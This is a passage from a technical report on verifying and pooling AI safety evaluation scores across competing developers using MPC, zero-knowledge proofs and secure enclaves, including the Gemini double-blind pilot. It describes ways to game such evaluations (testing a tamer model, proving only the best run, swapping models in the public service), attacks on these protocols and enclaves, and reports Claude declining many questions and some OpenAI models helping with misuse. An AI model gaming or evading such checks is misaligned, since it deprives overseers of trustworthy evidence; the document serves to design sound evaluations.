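Few systems support as many as six parties. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Shamir's method for larger groups, but only against passive corruption and only for image classifiers. It reduces traffic by hiding several secrets in one polynomial, which raises the polynomial's degree. Six developers could hide two secrets in each polynomial if they tolerated one passively corrupt member instead of two.

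*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles both active corruption and language models. Its traffic grows in proportion to the number of parties, whereas the demanding functions in earlier systems made traffic grow with the square of that number. Lv, Zhang and colleagues report that it runs up to 18.9 times as fast as existing frameworks.

Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the communication but takes far more computation. In *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) count 20 frameworks that have run language models of up to eight billion parameters this way. Das and colleagues report 52 seconds per token for one such system when it processes 32 requests together, and estimate about 28 minutes per token for a single request.

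Some much faster systems rely on weaker protection. *PermLLM* (2024) claims to return answers within seconds over a wide-area network by shuffling intermediate values instead of fully hiding them. Das and colleagues cite *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack that recovers a model's weights despite this kind of shuffling, so the method is unsuitable for valuable weights.

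### Four parties, one of them corrupt

A group needs at least four members to tolerate a corrupt one under the n/3 limit, and researchers have designed fast protocols for this case. *Fantastic Four* (Dalskov, Escudero and Keller, 2021) presents one of the simplest.

It splits each secret into four pieces that add up to it, and each party lacks a different piece. Suppose the developers want to multiply 12 and 7, again modulo 101:

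| Piece hidden from | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of 12 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 18 |
| Pieces of 7 | 20 | 35 | 10 | 43 |

The product is found by multiplying each piece of 12 by each piece of 7 and adding the results. At least two developers can compute each term. For example, C and D both know the pieces hidden from A and the pieces hidden from B, so both can work out 40 × 35 + 30 × 20, which is 81 modulo 101. To share this value with the others, C sends a masked version and D sends a short fingerprint of the same message, so the receiver can tell if one of them has lied. There are six pairs of developers, so each multiplication requires sending six numbers plus the fingerprints.

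A dot product also requires sending only six numbers, because each pair can add up all its terms first. Rounding the result raises this to ten. *Tetrad* (2021), a later four-party protocol, needs five in total. At that rate, the two million dot products in the seven-billion-parameter estimate would take about 80 megabytes per token, though the other functions would add much more.

The basic version of Fantastic Four offers security with abort, and an extension guarantees a result. Some earlier protocols guaranteed a result by identifying an honest party after someone cheated and handing it the whole computation. Among competing developers, that could give one company another's weights. In the extension, the remaining parties keep computing on shares, so no single party sees the data.

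Fantastic Four relies on computational tools for its masks and fingerprints, so its security is not perfect despite the favourable number of parties. To save time, the parties can continue the calculation before checking the fingerprints. *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* (2026) shows that one corrupt party can exploit this delay to break the privacy of Fantastic Four and three similar protocols, Trident, SWIFT and Quad. The researchers demonstrated the attack by changing one party's behaviour in a widely used implementation, and they propose repairs. Developers would need a repaired version before entering real weights.

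### Which evaluations are feasible?

The measured times give a rough idea of how long different tests would take on one set of machines:

| Evaluation | Basis | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images through a small classifier | Mosformer, active corruption, without preparation | 3 hours |
| 1,000 short texts through a BERT-sized classifier | Mosformer, active corruption, with preparation | 7 days |
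| 200 short multiple-choice questions, 7 billion parameters | SIGMA, passive corruption, including sending the keys | 13 hours |
| 1,000 answers of 300 tokens, 7 billion parameters | Puma, passive corruption | 19 months |
| One agent task of a million tokens, 7 billion parameters | Puma, passive corruption | 5 years |

Small classifiers are the most promising models to run inside the protocol. Many developers use them to screen prompts for dangerous requests, so B could test its attacks on A's filter while A kept the filter's weights secret. Three parties can already do this with protection against active corruption. The parties can process each text separately, so several sets of machines could share the work.

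Short multiple-choice tests are possible for models of moderate size, because each question needs only one pass through the model. However, the fast systems assume passive corruption. The largest ordinary model that any of the 62 systems has run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters. That record has stood since 2024, while the largest public models now have more than a trillion parameters.

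For a model with 405 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project that SIGMA would take 384 seconds per pass and need 4.9 terabytes of keys. Sending the keys for each question would take over an hour, so 200 questions would take about ten and a half days. A well-funded group might accept this for an important test, but it would also have to trust the dealer and assume that nobody deviates from the protocol.

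Counting harmful responses in free text is much harder, because each answer takes hundreds of passes through the model and another model may have to judge it inside the protocol. With a hundred sets of machines, the parties could generate the 1,000 answers in the table in about six days. A model with 70 billion parameters would take about ten times as long, according to Das and colleagues' projection for Puma.

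More machines would not help a long agent task in the same way, because each token depends on the ones before it. An agent also runs programs and reads files between its steps, so the parties would have to either reveal its commands to whoever operates those tools or run the tools inside the protocol.

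## What do the guarantees leave unprotected?

An MPC protocol computes the correct result from whatever the parties enter. If developer C enters a count of 10 instead of 20, the total falls from 66 to 56 and the average from 11 to 9.3. The other five developers will accept the wrong average even if C is the only corrupt party, which every limit for six developers allows. The imaginary trusted party would accept the false count too, and verifiable secret sharing doesn't prevent it because it only binds C to the number it enters.

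C could also enter a true count for the wrong model. It might test a version that refuses more requests than the one it sells, or add a hidden instruction, absent from the public service, that tells the model to be careful.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between proving that a program ran correctly and proving where its data came from. Neither proof shows that the data is true. For example, a proof can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is right.

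### Fixing the model in advance

A developer can use a cryptographic commitment to fix which model a score refers to. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names two properties that a commitment needs: it must hide its contents, and its owner must be unable to open it later to reveal different contents. For example, C could combine its weights with a long random number and publish a hash of the result. An auditor who later receives the weights and the random number can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

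Commitments that support the proofs described below take longer to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model. The developer has to do this only once for each version of the model, including every update.

A commitment stops C from switching models afterwards, but C could still commit to the tamer model. The group therefore needs evidence that both the score and the public service come from the committed version. The commitment should also cover more than the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes one that includes hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each token. A filter that runs as a separate model would need its own commitment.

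### Having someone sign the score

A digital signature shows who vouches for a number and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose an auditor runs the test on C's model and signs the count of 20. C enters the count and the signature, and the protocol uses their secret shares to check that they match. C can no longer enter 10, but the group now has to trust the auditor, who also learns C's count. If each developer chose a different auditor, no outsider would learn more than one count.

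Balan and colleagues describe a similar weakness in cameras that sign their photographs. Cropping a photograph invalidates its signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then viewers have to trust the software. Likewise, a signature on raw test records does not cover a count that someone later derives from them.

Incident counts, such as the number of times a model deleted files without permission, cannot be calculated from the model's weights, so the main safeguards are signatures and audits. A developer may still lie about a count it signs, but the signature is evidence against the developer if a regulator later inspects its records.

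### Proving the score

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply such proofs to test scores:

1. The developer commits to its weights.
2. It runs the test as usual and records the inputs and outputs.
3. It produces a proof for each answer, showing that the committed weights give that answer.
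4. It combines these into one proof that covers the score.

The developer can produce the proofs after the test, so they do not slow it down. Publishing the individual proofs would reveal the model's answers, which a rival could use to train a copy. South and colleagues therefore describe a combined proof that reveals only the score.

In a joint computation, the score must also stay secret, so C could publish a commitment to its count and prove that the committed model produces that count on the agreed prompts. When C secret-shares the count, the protocol would check that it matches the commitment.

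Verifying a proof takes much less work than repeating the computation, because the verifier can use random checks. For example, multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product, the verifier can multiply both sides by a random list of 1,000 numbers and compare the results, which takes only three million multiplications. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, a wrong product passes this check with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems apply similar checks to numbers that the prover has committed to.

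South and colleagues could prove only models up to the size of GPT-2. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a model with 32 billion parameters. FlashProve, which Anthropic presented in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), handles one with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves time by proving only a random sample of a model's layers. In the table, the figures for FlashProve come from Solberg, and those for zkGPT, zkLLM and *Seal, Then Sample* come from Song.

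| System | Model (parameters) | What it proves | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2 (13 billion) | One run | 803 s | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion) | One run | 22 s | Yes |
| *Seal, Then Sample*, 2026 | Llama 2 (70 billion) | 5 of 163 blocks | 1,259 s | No |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 220 s | Yes |

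At FlashProve's rate, proving 1,000 answers would take about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, if each answer and its prompt fit into 1,024 tokens. Generating 1,000 answers of 300 tokens inside an MPC protocol would take about 19 months at Puma's speed, even with a far smaller model. Proving is faster because the developer works with its own model and the prompts in plain form. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) still puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If another model judges the answers, the developer has to prove that model's work too.

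Hiding the weights is essential for proprietary models. Solberg estimates that without this protection, repeated proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, but its proofs contain some of the model's weights.

### What a valid proof can miss

As with pooled scores, the developer has to see the prompts, so proofs cannot keep an evaluator's test secret.

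The proven model may also differ slightly from the one on sale. Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary between machines, but Sable and FlashProve prove a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version gives a different most likely next token than the original model at 13.7% of positions in a standard text, so the two might refuse different requests. The score applies fully to the product only if the developer sells the whole-number version.

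Song's system avoids this by checking random samples of the original floating-point computation and tolerating small rounding differences. It has so far produced full proofs only for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. This may be acceptable to customers who worry about getting a cheaper model than they paid for, but in a safety test a few changed words can turn a harmful answer into a refusal. Lowering this limit to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

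Random choices during generation create another loophole. Suppose each of the 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of drawing a harmful answer from C's model. C would expect 20 harmful answers in a single run, but only about 13 if it ran the test ten times and proved only the best run. To prevent this, the developers can use MPC to generate a random seed after everyone has committed to a model, and require each model to use it.

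Fast proofs also assume that the developer making them has limited computing power, so the group has only computational assurance that the counts are genuine, even though it can add them with perfect security.

### Checking the public service

Proving a model's score does not prove that the same model answers customers. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge the developer to prove that the committed model produced a particular answer. Fifty random challenges would have a 99.5% chance of exposing a developer that used another model for 10% of its answers, but only about a 40% chance if it did so for 1%.

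The developer must not know in advance which responses it will have to prove, or it could use the right model only for those. In Song's design, the developer first commits to a record of each response and then has to prove a random selection of them. Proving a response with Song's prover takes roughly 100 times as long as producing it, so proving 1% of responses about doubles the computing work.

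Without proofs, outsiders can only compare the service's answers with known samples from the right model. Song reports that such tests fail when the provider substitutes another model in at most 20% of cases.

Spot checks require a public service, so they cannot cover unreleased models or versions without safeguards. Pooling secret scores is more valuable for these models, because rivals can already estimate a public model's score by running the test themselves, unless the test is secret.

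### What the result reveals

Even if every input is true, the published result may reveal too much. A and B can subtract their own counts of 12 and 7 from the total of 66 and learn that the other four counts add up to 47. If F leaves the group and the next total is 53, everyone can work out that F's count was 13, provided the other counts have not changed.

Several statistics together reveal more than each does alone. Suppose the developers publish the average of 11 and the variance of 23.7. A and B can work out that the squares of the other four counts add up to 675. Only five sets of four counts have this sum of squares and add up to 47:

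- 21, 11, 8 and 7
- 20, 13, 9 and 5
- 19, 15, 8 and 5
- 17, 17, 9 and 4
- 17, 16, 11 and 3

If the group also publishes the highest count, 20, only the second set remains. A full ranking then shows which developer has which count. A and B never break the protocol or see anyone else's shares.

Asynchronous networks make subtraction easier, because a different developer may be missing from each run. Suppose the group repeats the computation six times with the same counts, and each run leaves out a different developer:

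| Missing developer | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published total | 54 | 59 | 46 | 61 | 57 | 53 |

Each count is missing from exactly one total, so the six totals add up to five times the full total. They add up to 330, so the full total is 66. Subtracting each published total from 66 gives the count of the developer left out of that run, even though no run included everyone. An adversary who controls the network can arrange this by delaying a different developer in each run. Each run still meets the definition of security, because a trusted party that left out the same developer would have revealed the same total.

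### Limiting what the result reveals

The simplest precaution is a minimum group size. It prevents the group from publishing a total for two developers, from which each could work out the other's count. But a minimum of five would allow all six totals in the table, so the group also needs a rule about changes in membership.

The parties agree on the core set before they compute, so they can stop if it differs from the first run's. However, a developer could then block the second result by staying silent. For further statistics on the same counts, reusing the shares from the first run is better because it keeps the membership the same.

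Coarser results also help. If the group rounds its average to the nearest 5, the six developers' average of 11 and the average of 10.6 without F both become 10. An outsider who compares the two learns only that F's count is at most 36.

Rounding gives little protection if the developers can ask many questions. Ten well-chosen questions of the form "Is any count above this level?" are enough to find the highest count exactly. A corrupt developer can also learn about its rivals by entering false inputs. Suppose each developer privately learns its own rank, and developer A ranks third with its true count of 12. If A enters 8 in a repeat run and ranks fourth, it learns that one rival's count is between 8 and 12. The group should therefore decide in advance which statistics to compute and how often.

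### Why noise is costly with six inputs

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits leakage by adding random noise to the result. Changing one developer's count can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, where a smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. For ε = 1, this factor is about 2.7.

The amount of noise depends on how far one developer can move the result. If counts can range from 0 to R, changing one count can move the average of n counts by up to R/n. With the standard kind of noise, the average error is

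R / (nε).

For six developers with counts from 0 to 1,000 and ε = 1, this error is 167, while the true average is 11. The group could treat every count above 50 as 50, which would reduce the error to 8.3, but that is still most of the value they want to measure. With the 114 employers in the Boston study and the same range of 50, the error would be 0.44.

To reduce the error to 1, the six developers would need ε = 8.3. A published result could then be more than 4,000 times as likely with one value of C's count as with another, which is very weak protection.

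Counting flags needs less noise, because one developer can change the total by at most 1. But the true number of developers above 15 is also 1. With ε = 1 and rounding to the nearest whole number, the published count would be correct only 39% of the time.

Each additional result weakens the protection, because the ε values add up. Ten results with ε = 1 each guarantee only ε = 10 overall. The parties also have to generate the noise jointly inside the protocol, because a developer that chose the noise could subtract it. For a group of six, restricting the questions is usually more practical than adding enough noise to make the answers harmless.

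### Agreeing on what to measure

No protocol can make a poor test informative. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of producing no dangerous answers, yet a service that answers 100 million similar requests would produce about 10,000. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists reliable evaluation as an open problem, separate from verifying developers' claims about their models.

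An average can also hide the failures that matter most. South and colleagues give the example of facial recognition systems with good overall accuracy that work much better on white and male faces. A safety score could hide poor results in one language or for one type of attack. Before the run, the developers have to decide which breakdowns they need, because nobody can examine the individual answers afterwards.

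They must also agree on the details that affect the count, including the prompts, the model's settings, the definition of a harmful answer and how to treat partial refusals. If a model judges the answers, everyone must use the same version of it.

Every party should then inspect the code that computes the metric, because the protocol will execute any error or hidden instruction in it. A malicious programmer could make the program print the average as 11.020 instead of 11.000, so that the last two digits reveal C's count of 20. To guard against this, each developer can independently translate the agreed code into a circuit and compare the circuit's hash with the others' before entering any data.

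## What do developers and evaluators use today instead?

Developers already compare their models without MPC. The simplest way is to let a rival run its own tests on them.

### Testing a rival's public models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and published the results next to those of four of its own models. Anthropic published its findings on OpenAI's models on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

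In the exchange, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for invented facts, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements. o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

These results do not rank the models, and OpenAI did not intend them to. In one test, people had searched for conversations that made OpenAI's models disobey their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude did well, but conversations designed to mislead Claude might have exposed other weaknesses.

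The method depends on the goodwill of the model's owner, who could withdraw access and, as in most outside tests, read the prompts. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the tests in a dispute over terms of use, though both companies said the revocation was unrelated to the tests.

The two companies have since come close to a deal to stress-test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they and Google also plan a safety standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. The body could agree on common tests, which the 2025 exchange lacked.

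A trusted host can test all models in the same way and keep the test hidden from their owners. NIST, the US standards institute, has started a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data in its own closed environment (NIST, 2026). Developers who take part have to trust NIST with whatever they hand over.

### How an enclave proves what it runs

With a secure enclave, the parties rely mainly on a chip instead of an institution. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

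The chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops. It uses the key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only encrypted data.

The parties also need to know which software is handling their data. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the test program, the layer below it computes its hash. The chip signs the complete list of hashes, and this signed report is called an attestation. Each party checks three things:

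- The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate.
- The report contains a random number that the party has just sent, so it cannot be an old report.
- The hashes match those of the software that the party expects.

A hash identifies a program but does not reveal what the program does. Ideally, the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, so that anyone can inspect the code, rebuild the program and compare the hashes. The chip's firmware is closed-source, however, so the parties have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

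The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The parties use it to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside this enclave.

None of this helps if the approved program leaks data. The enclave's operating system must therefore block remote logins, and its programs must be unable to send out anything except the agreed result. Each side has to inspect the other's code, which may itself contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list can include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection.

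### From a rehearsal with GPT-2 to a test of Gemini

The nonprofit OpenMined first tried using secure enclaves for AI evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a test of GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public set of biology questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The test involved no real secrets, and the other side could see the model's architecture.

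The first test with real secrets followed in 2026. On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that two outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

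OpenMined's software, PySyft, coordinated the work. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has these steps:

1. The model owner and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them starts an enclave on a rented machine. In the pilot, this was a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.
2. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock model or mock prompts for the other to practise on.
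4. Each side uploads its real code and data over the encrypted connection.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out, and approves it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they have agreed should receive it. It then shuts down.

The AILuminate prompts, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted Gemini's answers and had its own staff judge them. AVERI therefore saw every answer, whereas an MPC protocol could have revealed only the score. Google saw neither prompts nor answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Trask and colleagues do not report how Gemini scored, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure,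 not the model's safety.

Enclaves could let evaluators study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Tinfoil (2026), a company whose enclave platform the project uses, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. Under this design, an auditor could record the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text, or alter them to see how its behaviour changes. The enclave would restrict and monitor what the auditor takes away.

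### What the evaluators had to accept

The pilot fell short of its design in two respects. Gemini normally runs on proprietary code, and rewriting it to use only public components would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted.

The other concession is that Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, although the enclave was meant to keep the prompts from Google. Google also publishes the expected hashes for the enclave's operating system. The operating system's source code is open and outsiders have validated its build process, but they cannot reproduce an individual build because it needs Google's private signing keys.

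Trask and colleagues argue that enclaves are trustworthy because a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat them. This argument is weaker when the cloud company also owns the model, as Google did. Google hosted the machine, supplied the code that nobody else could fully inspect and helped to verify the attestation. If its verification service had approved the wrong software, the evaluators might not have noticed. In the 2024 trial, Microsoft was the host and owned neither the model nor the questions. A neutral host and an independent verifier would be a simple improvement for the next pilot.

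### What the protection costs

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing time at less than 5%. They took this figure from a 2023 article on the technical blog of NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and did not measure it in the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code reviews the main bottleneck.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured the cost of an older kind of enclave that has no graphics processor. They ran Llama 3.1, a public model with eight billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. To fit the model into the enclave, they compressed its weights to four bits each. The two comparisons on ordinary processors used the compressed model as well, while the graphics processor ran the model at higher precision:

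| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced speed by only about 10% on the same number of cores, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. The summary of *Attestable Audits* gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a graphics processor to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

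Even the slow version, at 1.84 tokens per second, would generate 1,000 answers of 300 tokens in 45 hours for about $17, while MPC would take 19 months at Puma's speed for a model of similar size. The loss of accuracy may matter more than the time. Compression and other differences in the setup lowered the score on knowledge questions by 7.5 percentage points, so a developer could fairly object that the audit had tested a different model.

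Schnabl and colleagues' design partly addresses this objection. An enclave can compress the model and sign a statement linking the hash of the full version to the hash of the compressed one. This proves that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

After the test, the enclave signs another statement that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log. If the developer later serves customers from an enclave too, those customers can check that every answer comes from the audited model. The cryptographic proofs described earlier are so slow that a developer would normally supply them for only a random sample of answers.

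The largest models remain a problem, because they need many graphics processors. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step. But clusters create a new risk, since the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about the model even if the messages are encrypted.

### Whom does each method ask the parties to trust?

| Method | What the test's owner relies on | What the model's owner relies on | Who can stop the test |
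|---|---|---|---|
| Access through the owner's interface | The model's owner will not keep or train on the prompts, and will run the right model | The tester will not misuse its access | The model's owner |
| Trusted host | The host is honest, competent and secure | The same | The host |
| Secure enclave | The chip maker and cloud host do not collude, the hardware resists attack and the approved code does not leak | The same | Whoever started the enclave, or the cloud host |
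| MPC with guaranteed output delivery | No more than t of the n parties are corrupt | The same | Only a group of more than t parties |

Bucknall and colleagues argue that an evaluation is hard to trust fully if the evaluator has no privacy. By that standard, direct access is the weakest of the four methods, even when the companies are on good terms.

When there are only two parties, enclaves have an advantage over MPC because they protect each party from the other without further participants. With one evaluator and one developer, n = 2, and neither the n/3 nor the n/4 limit allows any corrupt party. To protect themselves with MPC, the two would have to bring in outsiders, or settle for computational security and let either side abort.

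If six developers placed their models in one enclave, a single flaw in the chip could reveal all the weights. MPC with t = 1 would keep the weights secret unless at least two of the six parties were corrupt.

The enclave's secrecy is also only computational. The weights reach it over an ordinary encrypted connection, so someone who recorded the traffic might be able to decrypt it years later. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype uses public-key encryption that a large quantum computer could break, though they note that a real system could use newer methods designed to resist such computers.

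### When the hardware fails

Researchers have repeatedly bypassed enclave protections. Schnabl and colleagues cite three examples from 2021 to 2025. One team inferred secrets by watching how encrypted memory changed. Another interfered with protected programs by sending false interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task to handle another. A third made two memory addresses refer to the same place to gain access to protected memory.

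Attacks like these are most useful to whoever controls the machine, which is another reason to choose a neutral host.

Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware. The attestation shows which version a chip is running, so the parties can refuse to send data to a chip with a known flaw. These measures don't protect against flaws only the attacker knows about, and they can't recover weights or prompts that have already leaked. If a chip's secret numbers leak, an attacker could use them to sign false attestations and make an ordinary computer look like an enclave.

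### MPC between enclaves from different makers

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test separately on enclaves from several makers. A false result would then differ from the others unless every enclave had failed in the same way. But each enclave would hold the full model and test, so one faulty chip could leak both.

MPC can remove this weakness. If each of the six developers runs its part of the protocol inside an enclave that holds only shares, an attacker who breaks one enclave learns nothing about the other developers' inputs. An intact enclave also prevents a dishonest developer from reading the shares on its own machine or changing the program, though the developer can still enter a false input or cut the connection.

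Enclaves make dishonest developers easier to tolerate. In a synchronous network, a dishonest developer whose enclave is intact can at worst stop sending messages, so it counts once towards the earlier limit for mixed faults instead of three times. A group of six developers could therefore tolerate two such members plus a third whose enclave an attacker has completely broken. In an asynchronous network, the enclaves could serve as the tamper-resistant counters that raise the limit to n/2, but security would then depend on computational assumptions.

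The choice of makers matters because a flaw in one design may affect every chip that uses it. Suppose A and B use Intel's enclaves, C and D use AMD's, and E and F use Amazon's. A flaw in any one design could corrupt both developers that use it. Perfect security is impossible because the three pairs together include everyone, as in the earlier example with shared hosts and investors. The developers would need at least four independent designs, or five if messages can be delayed without bound. Three would be enough in a synchronous network with a broadcast channel if the group accepted a negligible chance of error.

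Putting the parties inside enclaves suits small computations, such as pooling scores. It does not reduce the traffic between the parties, so it is no more practical than ordinary MPC for running a large language model.

The developers could therefore use both enclaves and MPC. The secret test would be run on each model in its own enclave, which would split the resulting count into shares, sign them and send them to the group. The six developers would then compute the average by MPC. C could no longer enter 10 instead of 20 without breaking its enclave, and no rival would learn C's count from the protocol. The test's owner would carry more of the risk, because its prompts would be in six enclaves and a flaw in any one of them could reveal them all. The same flaw would expose only one developer's model, unless it also affected the other developers' chips.
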